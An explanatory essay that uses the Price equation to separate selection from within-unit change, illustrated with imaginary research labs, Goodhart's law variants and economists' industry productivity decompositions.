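# Using the Price equation to separate selection effects from within-unit change

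## Proxies, selection and gaming

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average into two parts. One part arises because some members leave more successors than others, and the other because the members or their successors change. Economists and demographers use closely related formulas. The split is also relevant to a common problem with performance measures, in which a score stops tracking the valuable thing it once tracked. We can't tell from the average score alone whether people gamed the measure or high scorers stayed longer than the rest.

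Suppose that research labs in some field report more positive findings (results that support the hypothesis under test) every year, while the share of those findings that replicates falls. The labs may have changed their methods, for instance by dropping slow checks in order to publish more. Alternatively, each lab may have kept its methods, but labs whose methods yield many positive findings, true or not, may have trained more of the students who went on to found new labs. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) describe both explanations in *The natural selection of bad science*. They liken the second to the evolution of the giraffe's neck, which grew longer over generations because long-necked animals left more offspring, although no animal stretched its neck.

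The example is stylised, but researchers do face pressure to publish. Brischoux and Angelier, whose figures Smaldino and McElreath cite, found that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research organisation CNRS had an average of 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. This rise fits both explanations, since candidates may have written more or committees may have become more selective about publication counts.

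A unit is one member of the population we average over. Here the units are labs, but they could be firms, pupils or computer models. The goal is the quantity the measurer cares about, here the number of findings that hold up. The proxy is the quantity people measure and reward instead, here the number of positive findings. A unit's gap is its proxy score minus its goal score, with both on the same scale, so a lab with eight positive findings, four of which hold up, has a gap of four.

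People usually use proxies because the goal itself is hard to measure. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists familiar examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for welfare. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, adds that information about the goal may come too late. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate, but they must decide whether to accept it before anyone has that information.

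Gaming occurs when a unit, or someone acting for it, changes behaviour to raise the proxy without a matching gain in the goal. It need not involve fraud. For example, a lab head who stops repeating experiments to publish faster is gaming the publication count. In agentless degradation, a proxy becomes a worse guide to its goal even though nobody acts to raise the score. A lab head who learned loose methods as a student, and sincerely thinks they are sound, adds to the gap between proxy and goal without gaming.

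### Two histories with the same averages

An example with just four imaginary labs shows how hard it is to tell the cases apart. The last column gives the number of new labs that each lab's students start.

| Lab | Positive findings (proxy) | Findings that hold up (goal) | Gap | Successor labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
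| Mean | 5 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1 |

The mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the values divided by the number of units. The four labs report 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 positive findings, so the mean is 20 / 4 = 5 per lab.

Covariance expresses how far two quantities rise and fall together across the units. For each unit, take its distance from the mean on both quantities, multiply the two distances, and then average the products:

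Cov(x, y) = mean of (x − mean of x) × (y − mean of y)

The covariance between positive findings and successors is the average product of each lab's deviations from the two means. Lab A is 3 below the mean in findings and 1 below in successors, so its product is (−3) × (−1) = 3. Lab D is 3 above and 1 above, so its product is also 3. Labs B and C have exactly the average number of successors, so their products are zero. The four products sum to 6, and the covariance is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. A positive covariance means that labs with more positive findings tend to leave more successors. A negative one would mean that they tend to leave fewer, and zero would mean that there is no such tendency.

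If the old labs close and every successor copies its parent exactly, the new population has one lab like B, one like C and two like D. Together they report 26 positive findings, or 6.5 per lab, and 15 of the 26 hold up. The mean count has risen by 1.5, which equals the covariance just computed, as the Price equation implies. The share of findings that hold up has dropped from 65% to 58%, even though no lab changed its methods.

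In another history, the original four labs all stay open and leave no successors. Each cuts corners to report more positive findings. A and B report one more apiece, neither of which holds up. C and D report two more apiece, of which one holds up. The field again reports 26 positive findings, of which 15 hold up. The yearly averages alone show the same decline in both histories, though the cause is succession in one and gaming in the other.

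### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Such a decline is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The common version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither wording specifies how this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they say often occur together. They build on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each mechanism with a basketball example.

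Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. If the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, selecting the highest scores selects for large errors as well as high goal values. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is six foot three according to Garrabrant's post. The effect occurs with any inexact measure, but it is often mild, and Garrabrant points out that the option with the highest score is still the best bet. The size of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the correlation between proxy and goal weakens only very slowly under stronger selection if the errors are normally distributed, but can turn negative if they follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common.

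*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) models repeated selection in a population where offspring inherit a genetic value, with small mutations, but only individuals with the highest visible scores reproduce. The visible score is the genetic value plus noise. Letting fewer individuals reproduce speeds up genetic improvement at first, but past a threshold it slows improvement, because those selected are mainly lucky and the population loses some of its best genotypes. This happens even though no individual in the model changes its behavior in response to selection. However, the model does not reproduce the puzzle of the labs, because noise is drawn afresh each generation and parents do not pass on their luck. For the gap to widen year after year, whatever inflates the scores has to be heritable. Smaldino and McElreath argue that research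 methods are at least partly heritable, because students learn them from mentors and other labs imitate the successful ones.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores outside the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. The link may have been an approximation that was good enough for ordinary values, or conditions may really differ at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge can read too low in winds faster than it was designed for. Being tall helps in some sports, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at eight foot eleven, needed leg braces to walk. Among labs with ordinary output, more positive findings may well indicate more skill, but perhaps only labs that test carelessly can reach an extraordinary count.

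In causal Goodhart, the regulator (Manheim and Garrabrant's term for whoever steers by the proxy) intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A planner who uses a model of wind speed to site a great many windmills in one place slows the wind that the model assumed. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller makes the same kind of mistake. If a funder persuaded journals to accept weaker evidence, every lab's count would go up without any more discoveries. Garrabrant's test is whether the problem disappears when one selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of making it high.

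Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own, as when aspiring basketball professionals lie about their height. Another example is the story behind the term "cobra effect", which may be legend: British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant also place Campbell's law closest to this variant. That law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it monitors.

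Only the adversarial variant needs an agent who responds to the measure. The regressional and extremal variants need only selection, so either can produce agentless degradation. Causal Goodhart does not fit neatly as either gaming or agentless degradation. The units may be entirely passive, but someone acted to raise the score, so the degradation is not agentless. Whether it counts as gaming depends on whom that person acted for. For example, a teacher who alters grades to make a class look better is gaming on the pupils' behalf.

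### Proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, think that these distinctions conceal a single phenomenon, which they call proxy failure. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy. An agent may be an embryo or a pattern of connections in the brain, and it need not do anything. They argue that pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal.

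John and colleagues open with a case of incentives. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi paid for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents started rat farms. Selection led to a similar result in pregnancy. According to the account that John and colleagues adopt, primate mothers originally used a hormone level as a sign that an early embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic of the hormone, and over many generations the amounts that embryos make and mothers require have grown enormous. John and colleagues reason that incentives and selection are both searches through possible ways of scoring well, and that a long enough search finds the easy ways, whether a mind conducts it, as in Hanoi, or random variation does, as in embryos.

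John and colleagues do not claim that every proxy must fail. A firm whose internal targets are misleading enough goes bankrupt, which limits how far such targets can drift. Some biological signals depend so directly on health that an animal cannot fake them. Other proxies stay informative even as they inflate. If every lab's count rose by the same amount, the counts would rank the labs as well as before. Neth borrows the term but uses it more strictly, for cases where maximising the proxy eventually reduces the goal itself. In one of Neth's examples, true value is the sum of two goods that compete for resources, and the proxy tracks only one of them. Maximising the proxy leaves a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who began with three of each good and a small gain for someone who began with two of each. In the imaginary labs, the mean gap widened from 1.75 to 2.75, which is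 a divergence in John and colleagues' sense. But the number of findings that hold up rose slightly, so the proxy had not yet failed by Neth's standard.

The unified account is persuasive about when to expect trouble, though it rests mostly on parallels between cases. John and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal model of the common mechanism and that the role they give to complexity has not yet been rigorously tested. Their account is less useful for deciding what to do about a proxy that has already drifted.

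### Why the cause matters for the remedy

If labs are gaming the count, audits and penalties give them a reason to stop. Garrabrant suggests hiding the measure from people who would otherwise aim at it, which may also help. If the cause is succession, secrecy does not help, because a committee that counts papers in private still hires the candidates with the most papers.

Retraining does little better. Suppose a funder retrains one of the two labs like D in the second generation of the imaginary field, and it now reports only the four findings that hold up. The other still reports eight, attracts the students and founds the next labs, so the effect of the training ends when the retrained lab does. Penalties have a similar weakness, since a lab that believes in its methods sees no misconduct to give up. A penalty severe enough to make a lab lose its students would have an effect, but by changing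 which labs leave successors. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* traces the problem to this selection: methods get worse without any strategic behaviour as long as hiring and promotion form a bottleneck and the numbers that get people through it are associated with less rigour.

Rewarding something better than raw counts would weaken gaming and selection at once, even without the diagnosis. The diagnosis is still useful, because the new criterion will be another proxy, and where the cause is succession, the benefit will arrive only as fast as new labs replace old ones.

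The closest thing to a real trial of retraining is the long campaign to raise statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Methodologists have urged researchers to raise it since the early 1960s. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, and found no upward trend. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24, which means that such studies miss about three in four of them. The advice failed, but the lack of a trend does not explain why. Researchers may have ignored it because they knew that small studies benefited them, or those who followed it may have lost out to those who did not. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture and call the available evidence insufficient, which is partly why they turned to simulated labs. Separating the two explanations in a real field would require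 following each lab and its successors over time, recording how many successors each lab left and what each successor changed.

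## The Price equation step by step

In the first history of the four imaginary labs, every successor copied its parent exactly, so a single covariance accounted for the whole rise in the average. Successors usually differ from their parents, so the Price equation has a second term for those differences. The two terms always add up to the exact change in the average.

### Price's two papers

George Price (1922–1975) worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and at Bell Laboratories, as a science journalist, and as a computer developer at IBM before he took up evolution at the Galton Laboratory in London (Gardner, 2020, *Price's equation made clear*).

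*Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970, *Nature*) shows that the change in a gene's frequency from parents to offspring equals the covariance between how much of the gene each parent carries and how many offspring it has, divided by the average number of offspring. This holds when parents pass on a fair sample of their genes. For other cases, Price added a second term.

The paper also has an example from outside genetics. If students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter the course and those who complete it. If IQs change during the course, the fuller formula applies. Price valued these formulas as an aid to reasoning and did not expect them to make calculations easier. He was surprised that nobody seemed to have noticed such a simple relation. The geneticists Robertson and Li had in fact already published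 similar covariance formulas, as Frank (2012) notes in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

In 1972 Price extended the equation to units that contain smaller units, such as groups of animals. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who was in contact with Price, used this mathematics in work on selection among relatives in 1970 and on selection among groups in 1975. Price also drafted a general theory of selection meant to cover all fields of science. Frank found the manuscript among Hamilton's papers and had it published in 1995.

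### Deriving the equation

The derivation needs only the definition of an average and some rearranging. Let i stand for any unit in the earlier population. Its share of that population is qᵢ, and its value on the measure is zᵢ. The mean is

z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ

where Σ means "add up over all the units". With four equal labs, every q is ¼ and this is the ordinary average. Unequal shares allow for cases where some units count for more, as large firms do in an industry.

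For the later population, we sort the units by the earlier unit they came from. The share of the later population that came from unit i is qᵢ′, and the average value among those successors is zᵢ′. The later mean is therefore

z̄′ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′

The label i always refers to ancestry. If a parent 160 cm tall has a child who grows to 170 cm, the child counts towards the average height of the 160 cm parent's offspring, even if other parents were 170 cm tall.

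Two more definitions connect the populations. A unit's relative fitness is its share of the later population divided by its share of the earlier one, wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ. A value of 2 means that the unit's share has doubled. The change in a unit's value is Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ. The change in the mean is

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

By the two definitions, qᵢ′ is the same as qᵢwᵢ, and zᵢ′ is the same as zᵢ + Δzᵢ. Substituting these gives

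Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Multiplying out the bracket gives

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Each of these sums is an average over the earlier units. If we write E for such an average, the line becomes

Δz̄ = E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz)

The last step is to show that E(wz) − E(z) is a covariance. Relative fitness averages 1, because Σ qᵢwᵢ = Σ qᵢ′, and the later shares add up to 1. The covariance of w and z is thus the average of (w − 1)(z − z̄). Multiplied out, this is E(wz) − z̄E(w) − E(z) + z̄. Since E(w) is 1 and E(z) is z̄, it reduces to E(wz) − E(z). The result is the Price equation:

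Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the part of the change that comes from units gaining or losing share. The within-unit term, E(wΔz), is the part that comes from units, or their successors, changing their own values. Biologists usually call it the transmission term because in their examples the change happens between parent and offspring.

Many authors let w stand for the number of successors instead of relative fitness, so they have to divide both terms by the average number of successors. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (Duthie and Luque, 2025) gives an example with three plants that bear 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 kg of fruit and leave one, one and two offspring. Better soil adds 0.1 kg to every offspring's yield. The average number of offspring is 4/3, so the relative fitnesses are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5. Mean yield rises from 1.1 to 1.3 kg, and selection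 and the soil each contribute 0.1 kg of the rise.

### The four labs with imperfect copies

The four labs have the same numbers of findings and successors as before, but this time some successors differ from their parents. B's successor reports 5 findings, C's reports 6, and D's two report 9 each. The average number of successors is 1, so each lab's relative fitness equals its number of successors.

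| Lab | Findings (z) | Relative fitness (w) | Successors' findings (z′) | Change (Δz) | w × z | w × Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Mean of the four | 5 | 1 | | | 6.5 | 0.75 |

The four new labs report 5 + 6 + 9 + 9 = 29 findings, an average of 7.25, so the mean has risen by 2.25. The selection term is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, the same as when the successors were exact copies. The within-unit term is 0.75. D's rise counts twice in this term because D has two successors. Lab A adds nothing to it because it has no successors to compare it with.

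We can also see the two terms by following each lab's contribution to the mean, which is its share times its value. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) treats the Price equation as a form of the product rule, the rule in calculus for how a product changes when both of its factors change. For a single unit the rule is

q′z′ − qz = (q′ − q)z + q′(z′ − z)

Lab D, with eight findings, grows from a quarter of the field to a half, which adds ¼ × 8 = 2 to the mean. Lab A, with two findings, falls from a quarter to nothing, which removes ¼ × 2 = 0.5. B and C keep their shares, so the selection term is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

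The second part of the rule multiplies each change in value by the later share. D has half of the later field, so it contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the within-unit term, and B contributes ¼ × 1 = 0.25. Half of D's contribution arises only because D grew as well as changed in value. In other ways of splitting the total, including some that economists use, that half falls outside the within-unit term.

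The two terms can also have opposite signs, so an average can stay steady while two large changes cancel out. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) gives the example of a shop with three apples, whose quality scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper handles all of them, which lowers each score by 0.05, and buys the best one. Average quality goes from 0.5 in the shop to 0.85 in the basket. Selection adds 0.4 and handling subtracts 0.05. The damage to the two apples left behind does not enter the sum, because their relative fitness is zero.

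### Selection inside a unit

The within-unit term covers everything that can change a unit's value. This may include selection among the unit's parts, such as a lab's lines of research, a firm's plants, or an animal's cells. If a unit's value is the average of its parts' values, we can apply the Price equation again within the unit, treating the parts as the population.

Let yᵢⱼ be the value of part j of unit i, and let vᵢⱼ be the part's relative fitness inside the unit, meaning its later share of the unit divided by its earlier share. The change in unit i is then

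Δzᵢ = Covᵢ(v, y) + Eᵢ(vΔy)

The subscript i shows that the covariance and the average run over the parts of that one unit. Putting this in place of Δz in the original equation gives the nested decomposition:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w Covᵢ(v, y)] + E[w Eᵢ(vΔy)]

The first term is selection between units, the second is selection among the parts of each unit, and the third is change in the parts themselves. If the parts have parts of their own, we can split the third term in the same way.

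Suppose lab D divides its time equally between two lines of research. The first would yield 6 positive findings if it took up all of the lab's time, and the second would yield 10. With half the time each, they yield 3 + 5 = 8. D's two successors keep both lines but give the first 25% of their time and the second 75%. They report 1.5 + 7.5 = 9 findings each, on average, although neither line has become more productive.

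The first line has a relative fitness of 25/50 = 0.5, and the second has 75/50 = 1.5. Their values lie 2 below and 2 above the lab's mean of 8. The covariance is therefore [(−0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 2)] / 2 = 1, which accounts for all of D's rise from 8 to 9. If lab B has only one line, its rise from 4 to 5 must be a change in the line itself. The total change of 2.25 now has three parts: 1.5 from selection between labs, 0.5 from selection between lines within labs, and 0.25 from change within a line.

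"Selection" here means only a shift in shares. The arithmetic is the same whether the successors moved their time to the second line to publish more or a funder cut the first line's grant.

We can also group units into larger ones. Suppose A and B belong to one university and C and D to another, and we count successors with their parents' university. The universities start with equal shares and average 3 and 7 findings per lab. The first university's share falls to 25% and its average rises to 5, while the second's share grows to 75% and its average rises to 8. With universities as the units, the selection term is 1 and the within-unit term is 1.25, compared with 1.5 and 0.75 when labs were the units. The difference of 0.5 is selection among labs inside each university, which becomes part of the within-unit term when universities are the units.

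Neither answer is wrong, but a claim that selection caused most of a change means little until we know which units it refers to. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, adds that the mathematics works for any grouping, even one with no biological meaning, so the terms would still add up if we grouped the labs alphabetically.

Selection can also work in opposite directions at different levels. In certain yeasts, shortened copies of the mitochondrial genome (the DNA in a cell's energy-producing structures) replicate faster than full copies. According to Frank, the short copies can therefore spread inside a cell even though they make the individual less fit. Altruism among animals can also involve opposing effects, because an altruist may do worse than the rest of its group while helping the group do better than others. The nested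 equation gave biologists a way to weigh the two effects. According to Gardner, it also helped settle a long dispute by showing that kinship-based and group-based explanations are two ways of dividing up the same covariance.

### Links between earlier and later units

To use the equation, we need to link every later unit to an earlier one. The link need not involve reproduction. For Mann's apples, each apple in the basket is its own successor. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* likewise allows an individual that survives to count as its own descendant, so the equation can handle populations with overlapping generations. If students from two labs found a new lab together, we can credit half of it to each original lab. Earlier units can lack successors, in which case their relative fitness is zero.

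The equation balances even if the links are wrong, so a correct total doesn't show that the links are right. Suppose the records mistakenly credit one of D's two successors to lab A. Every lab then appears to have left one successor, so every relative fitness is 1 and the selection term is zero. Lab A appears to have gone from 2 findings to 9, and the within-unit term becomes (7 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. This one false entry makes a change that came mostly from selection seem to come entirely from within the labs.

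Some later units have no ancestor in the earlier population. For example, a lab may move in from another field, or a company may found one from scratch. Duthie and Luque describe the Price equation as complete and exact for closed populations, which no unit enters from outside or leaves. In *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009) remove this restriction by allowing any pattern of links between earlier and later units, including units with several ancestors or none. They recover the Price equation as a special case.

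Frank gives a simplified version of their formula. Let p be the fraction of the later population that has no ancestor, and let n̄ be the average value of these newcomers. Then

Δz̄ = (1 − p)[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] + p(n̄ − z̄)

The terms in square brackets cover only the later units that have ancestors. The last term compares the newcomers with the earlier mean. Suppose a fifth lab, with 10 positive findings, joins the four successors from outside. The later mean is 39 / 5 = 7.8, a rise of 2.8, and p is one fifth. Selection contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, change within units contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the newcomer contributes 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1.

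Mann instead counts newcomers in the second term, as another source of change besides selection. This is consistent, but it makes gaming harder to identify because the term then combines the arrival of careless labs with existing labs' decisions to become careless. The selection term likewise doesn't distinguish labs that leave for another field from labs that fail, since both have a relative fitness of zero.

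### Traits that are not numbers

Covariance requires numbers, but populations can also change in non-numerical traits such as color or type of method. Mann imagines a shop with equal numbers of red, green and blue balls, from which a child takes all the red ones. We could number the colors and apply the usual equation, but the average would rise, fall or stay the same depending on how we numbered them.

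Mann's version of the equation describes the change in the whole distribution instead of an average. It represents red as the list (1, 0, 0), green as (0, 1, 0) and blue as (0, 0, 1). The weighted mean of these lists gives the share of each color, which starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). When the child takes only red balls, selection changes the shares by (+⅔, −⅓, −⅓). If half of the chosen balls then turn green, the second term is (−½, +½, 0). The total change is (+⅙, +⅙, −⅓), and the child ends up with equal numbers of red and green balls.

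Applying the ordinary equation separately to "red or not", "green or not" and "blue or not" gives the same result, and statisticians could already do that. Mann concedes that the step is small, but prefers a single equation because each ball has only one color, and because selection can alter a distribution without changing any average.

### Why the equation does not give a forecast

We can't apply the equation again, starting from the later population, with only the data in the table. We calculated the two terms from the number of successors each lab left and what those successors reported, and we don't have these facts for the new labs, which report 5, 6, 9 and 9 findings. The table is consistent with different results for the next step. If each new lab leaves one exact copy, the mean stays at 7.25. If the two labs with 9 findings leave two exact copies each and the others leave none, the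 mean rises to 9.

Biologists say that the equation lacks dynamic sufficiency, meaning it does not contain enough information to project change forward in time. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* treats this as an obstacle to overcome before the equation can become a useful tool in mathematical biology. Frank objects that the limitation comes from the information we start with, not from the equation. He argues that, given the same information and assumptions, the Price equation can project as far ahead as any other method.

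The selection term equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against z, multiplied by the variance of z, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Gardner stresses that this is exact even if the true relation is curved. The variance among the original labs is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5, so the slope is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 successors per finding. Among the new labs the variance is only about 3.19. One plausible assumption is that the relation between findings and successors stays the same, so the slope is still 0.3. The next selection term would then be about 0.3 × 3.19 = 0.96, down from 1.5 because the labs have become more alike.

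This gets us one step further, provided the slope stays constant. To go on, we would need to know the variance among the labs after that step, which depends on which labs leave successors and how the successors change. The within-unit term also needs assumptions. For example, we might suppose that labs add one finding per generation, but the Price equation doesn't imply that they do.

Critics see this as evidence that the equation is empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but doesn't help anyone plan a match. Gardner answers that a child learning the game does need to know that goals decide it. He argues that the equation likewise defines selection, and a definition need not predict anything. This defense is reasonable for a proxy that has already drifted, since the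 task is to divide up a change that has happened. Predicting whether the drift will continue requires a model of how units gain successors and how they change.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a population by giving each type a fitness and setting the probability that a parent of one type has offspring of another. These rules and the starting share of each type determine every later generation, and the Price equation follows from them. When the quantity of interest is fitness itself, the selection term equals the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, so it cannot be negative. The second term can still be negative if offspring tend to be less fit than their parents. Average fitness is therefore certain to increase only if mutation rates are very low.

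## How economists split an industry average

An industry's average productivity rises when its firms make more with the same workers and machines. It also rises when the better firms grow at the others' expense, or when weak firms close and stronger ones open. The difference matters for policy because growth inside firms is a reason to support training and research, while growth through turnover is a reason to make firms easier to start and close. Turnover is large. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) report in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* that more than one in ten US jobs disappears each year and more than one in ten is new. Only about a tenth of this movement is between narrowly defined industries.

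Industry productivity is a weighted average of firms' productivity, so the Price equation applies to it, with firms as the units. Economists use their own formulas, which give the same total but divide it differently. Much of the reasoning behind these formulas appears in two older methods for comparing groups.

### Death rates and wage gaps

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to compare the death rates, or other rates, of two populations. If 10% of a town's people are over 65, and each year 40 in every 1,000 of them and 2 in every 1,000 younger people die, the overall rate is 5.8 per 1,000. In a second town, 30% of people are over 65 and their death rate is 30 per 1,000, while the rate among younger people is the same as in the first town. The second town's overall rate is 10.4, although neither age group has a higher death rate than in the first. Kitagawa's method multiplies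 the difference in each age group's share by the average of the two towns' death rates for that age group, which gives (0.2 × 35) − (0.2 × 2) = 6.6. It then multiplies each difference in death rates by the average of the two towns' shares in that group, which gives 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The larger share of older people adds 6.6 deaths per 1,000 and their lower death rate removes 2, which accounts for the whole difference of 4.6. Kitagawa also offered a version with a third part for the interaction of the two differences.

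The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a similar method for wage gaps in 1973. It starts with a separate regression for each group, an equation that predicts wages from characteristics such as schooling. Suppose workers in one group average 14 years of schooling and earn $2 an hour for each year, while workers in the other average 12 years and earn $1.50 an hour for each. Average wages are then $28 and $18 an hour. Valued at the first group's rate, the two extra years of schooling explain $4 of the $10 gap and leave $6 unexplained. At the second group's rate, they explain $3 and leave $7. Oaxaca read the unexplained part as the effect of discrimination. According to *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to health in the UK, it also includes the contribution of factors missing from the data. Neither economist knew of Kitagawa's work. Oaxaca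 and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is the special case of a linear regression in which the outcome is yes or no and every characteristic is a set of categories, such as age groups. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* derives both methods from the same product rule as the Price equation.

### Firms that grow, improve or close

Kitagawa could compare the over-65s in one town with the over-65s in the other. A closed firm has no later productivity to compare, and a new firm has no earlier one. Baily, Hulten and Campbell dealt with this in 1992 by counting the whole contribution of new firms as a gain and the whole contribution of closed firms as a loss. Let q and q′ again be a unit's earlier and later shares, and z and z′ its earlier and later values. We write Σ(stay), Σ(new) and Σ(exit) for sums over continuing, new and closed units. Their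 formula is then

Δz̄ = Σ(stay) qΔz + Σ(stay) z′Δq + Σ(new) q′z′ − Σ(exit) qz

To apply it to the four labs with imperfect copies, we treat D's two successors as one lab that doubles its share from a quarter to a half. Lab A closes. B and D each gain one finding, so the first term is (¼ × 1) + (¼ × 1) = 0.5. D's growth adds ¼ × 9 = 2.25. Closing A subtracts ¼ × 2 = 0.5, which is odd because A was the weakest lab and its closure raised the average.

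Foster and colleagues remove this oddity by comparing each firm that gains or loses share with the industry's earlier mean:

Δz̄ = Σ(stay) qΔz + Σ(stay) (z − z̄)Δq + Σ(stay) ΔqΔz + Σ(new) q′(z′ − z̄) − Σ(exit) q(z − z̄)

The within term is still 0.5. The second term, the between term, covers shifts of share among continuing firms. Only D changes its share, so this term is ¼ × (8 − 5) = 0.75. The third, the cross term, multiplies each firm's change in share by its change in value, which for D is ¼ × 1 = 0.25. The exit term, from the closure of A, is now ¼ × (5 − 2) = 0.75. In this example, which has no new labs, the between and exit terms add up to the Price equation's selection term, 1.5, and the within and cross terms add up to its within-unit term, 0.75.

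The cross term exists because D both grew and improved, and the two snapshots don't show which happened first. Suppose we had yearly records. If D doubled its share and then gained a finding, the gain would be weighted by the larger share and count as ½ × 1. The within total would be 0.75, with no cross term. If D gained the finding first, it would count as ¼ × 1, and the within total would be 0.5. The remaining 0.25 would be added to selection, because D would have had nine findings instead of eight when it doubled. A lab that starts cutting corners and grows as a result follows the second order, so part of the reward for gaming can appear as selection in yearly data and as within-unit change in the Price equation over the whole period.

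Griliches and Regev (1992), in *Productivity and Firm Turnover in Israeli Industry*, found that most productivity growth among Israeli industrial firms from 1979 to 1988 took place within firms. Their formula avoids a separate cross term by averaging over time, much as Kitagawa averaged over two populations. Let q̃ and z̃ be a firm's average share and average value over the two dates, and let M be the average of the industry's earlier and later means. Then

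Δz̄ = Σ(stay) q̃Δz + Σ(stay) (z̃ − M)Δq + Σ(new) q′(z′ − M) − Σ(exit) q(z − M)

D's average share is 0.375, so the within term is (0.25 × 1) + (0.375 × 1) = 0.625, which is 0.5 plus half of the cross term. The other half goes to the between term, which also changes because D's average value of 8.5 exceeds M, which is 6.125, by less than D's earlier value exceeded the earlier mean. The between term is therefore 0.25 × 2.375, or about 0.594. A's closure adds 0.25 × (6.125 − 2), or about 1.031.

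### The baseline for entry and exit

The three formulas count the same closure of A as −0.5, 0.75 and 1.031 because each compares A with a different baseline. Baily, Hulten and Campbell in effect use zero, Foster and colleagues use the earlier mean of 5, and Griliches and Regev use 6.125, which partly reflects improvements that happened while A was closing.

Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, object to using any single baseline for both entry and exit. If every firm in an industry has productivity 100 at the start and 110 at the end, and new firms replace a fifth of the old ones in between, the average rises by 10, just as it would without turnover. Yet the formula of Foster and colleagues attributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 of the 10 points to entry, because the new firms are more productive than the old average. Griliches and Regev's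 formula attributes one point to entry and one to exit.

Melitz and Polanec instead compare closing firms with the survivors at the earlier date, and new firms with the survivors at the later date. For the survivors they use a method that Olley and Pakes published in 1996, which divides a weighted average into a plain mean, where every firm counts equally, and a covariance between share and productivity, positive when the larger firms are the more productive ones. The full formula is

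Δz̄ = Δm + Δcov + Q′(new) × (N′ − S′) + Q(exit) × (S − X)

Here m is the survivors' unweighted mean, and cov is their weighted mean minus m, with their shares rescaled to add up to 1. Q(exit) and Q′(new) are the total shares of closing and new firms. S and S′ are the survivors' weighted means at the two dates, X is the mean of the closing firms, and N′ is the mean of the new firms.

In the example, the survivors are B, C and D. Their plain mean rises from 6 to 20/3, so the within term is about 0.667. The covariance starts at zero, because each survivor had a third of the survivors' total, and ends at 7.25 − 6.667, or about 0.583. A's closure adds ¼ × (6 − 2) = 1.

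| Formula | Within | Shifts among continuing labs | Cross | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | 0.75 | 0.75 | none | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Baily, Hulten and Campbell | 0.5 | 2.25 | none | −0.5 | 2.25 |
| Foster and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
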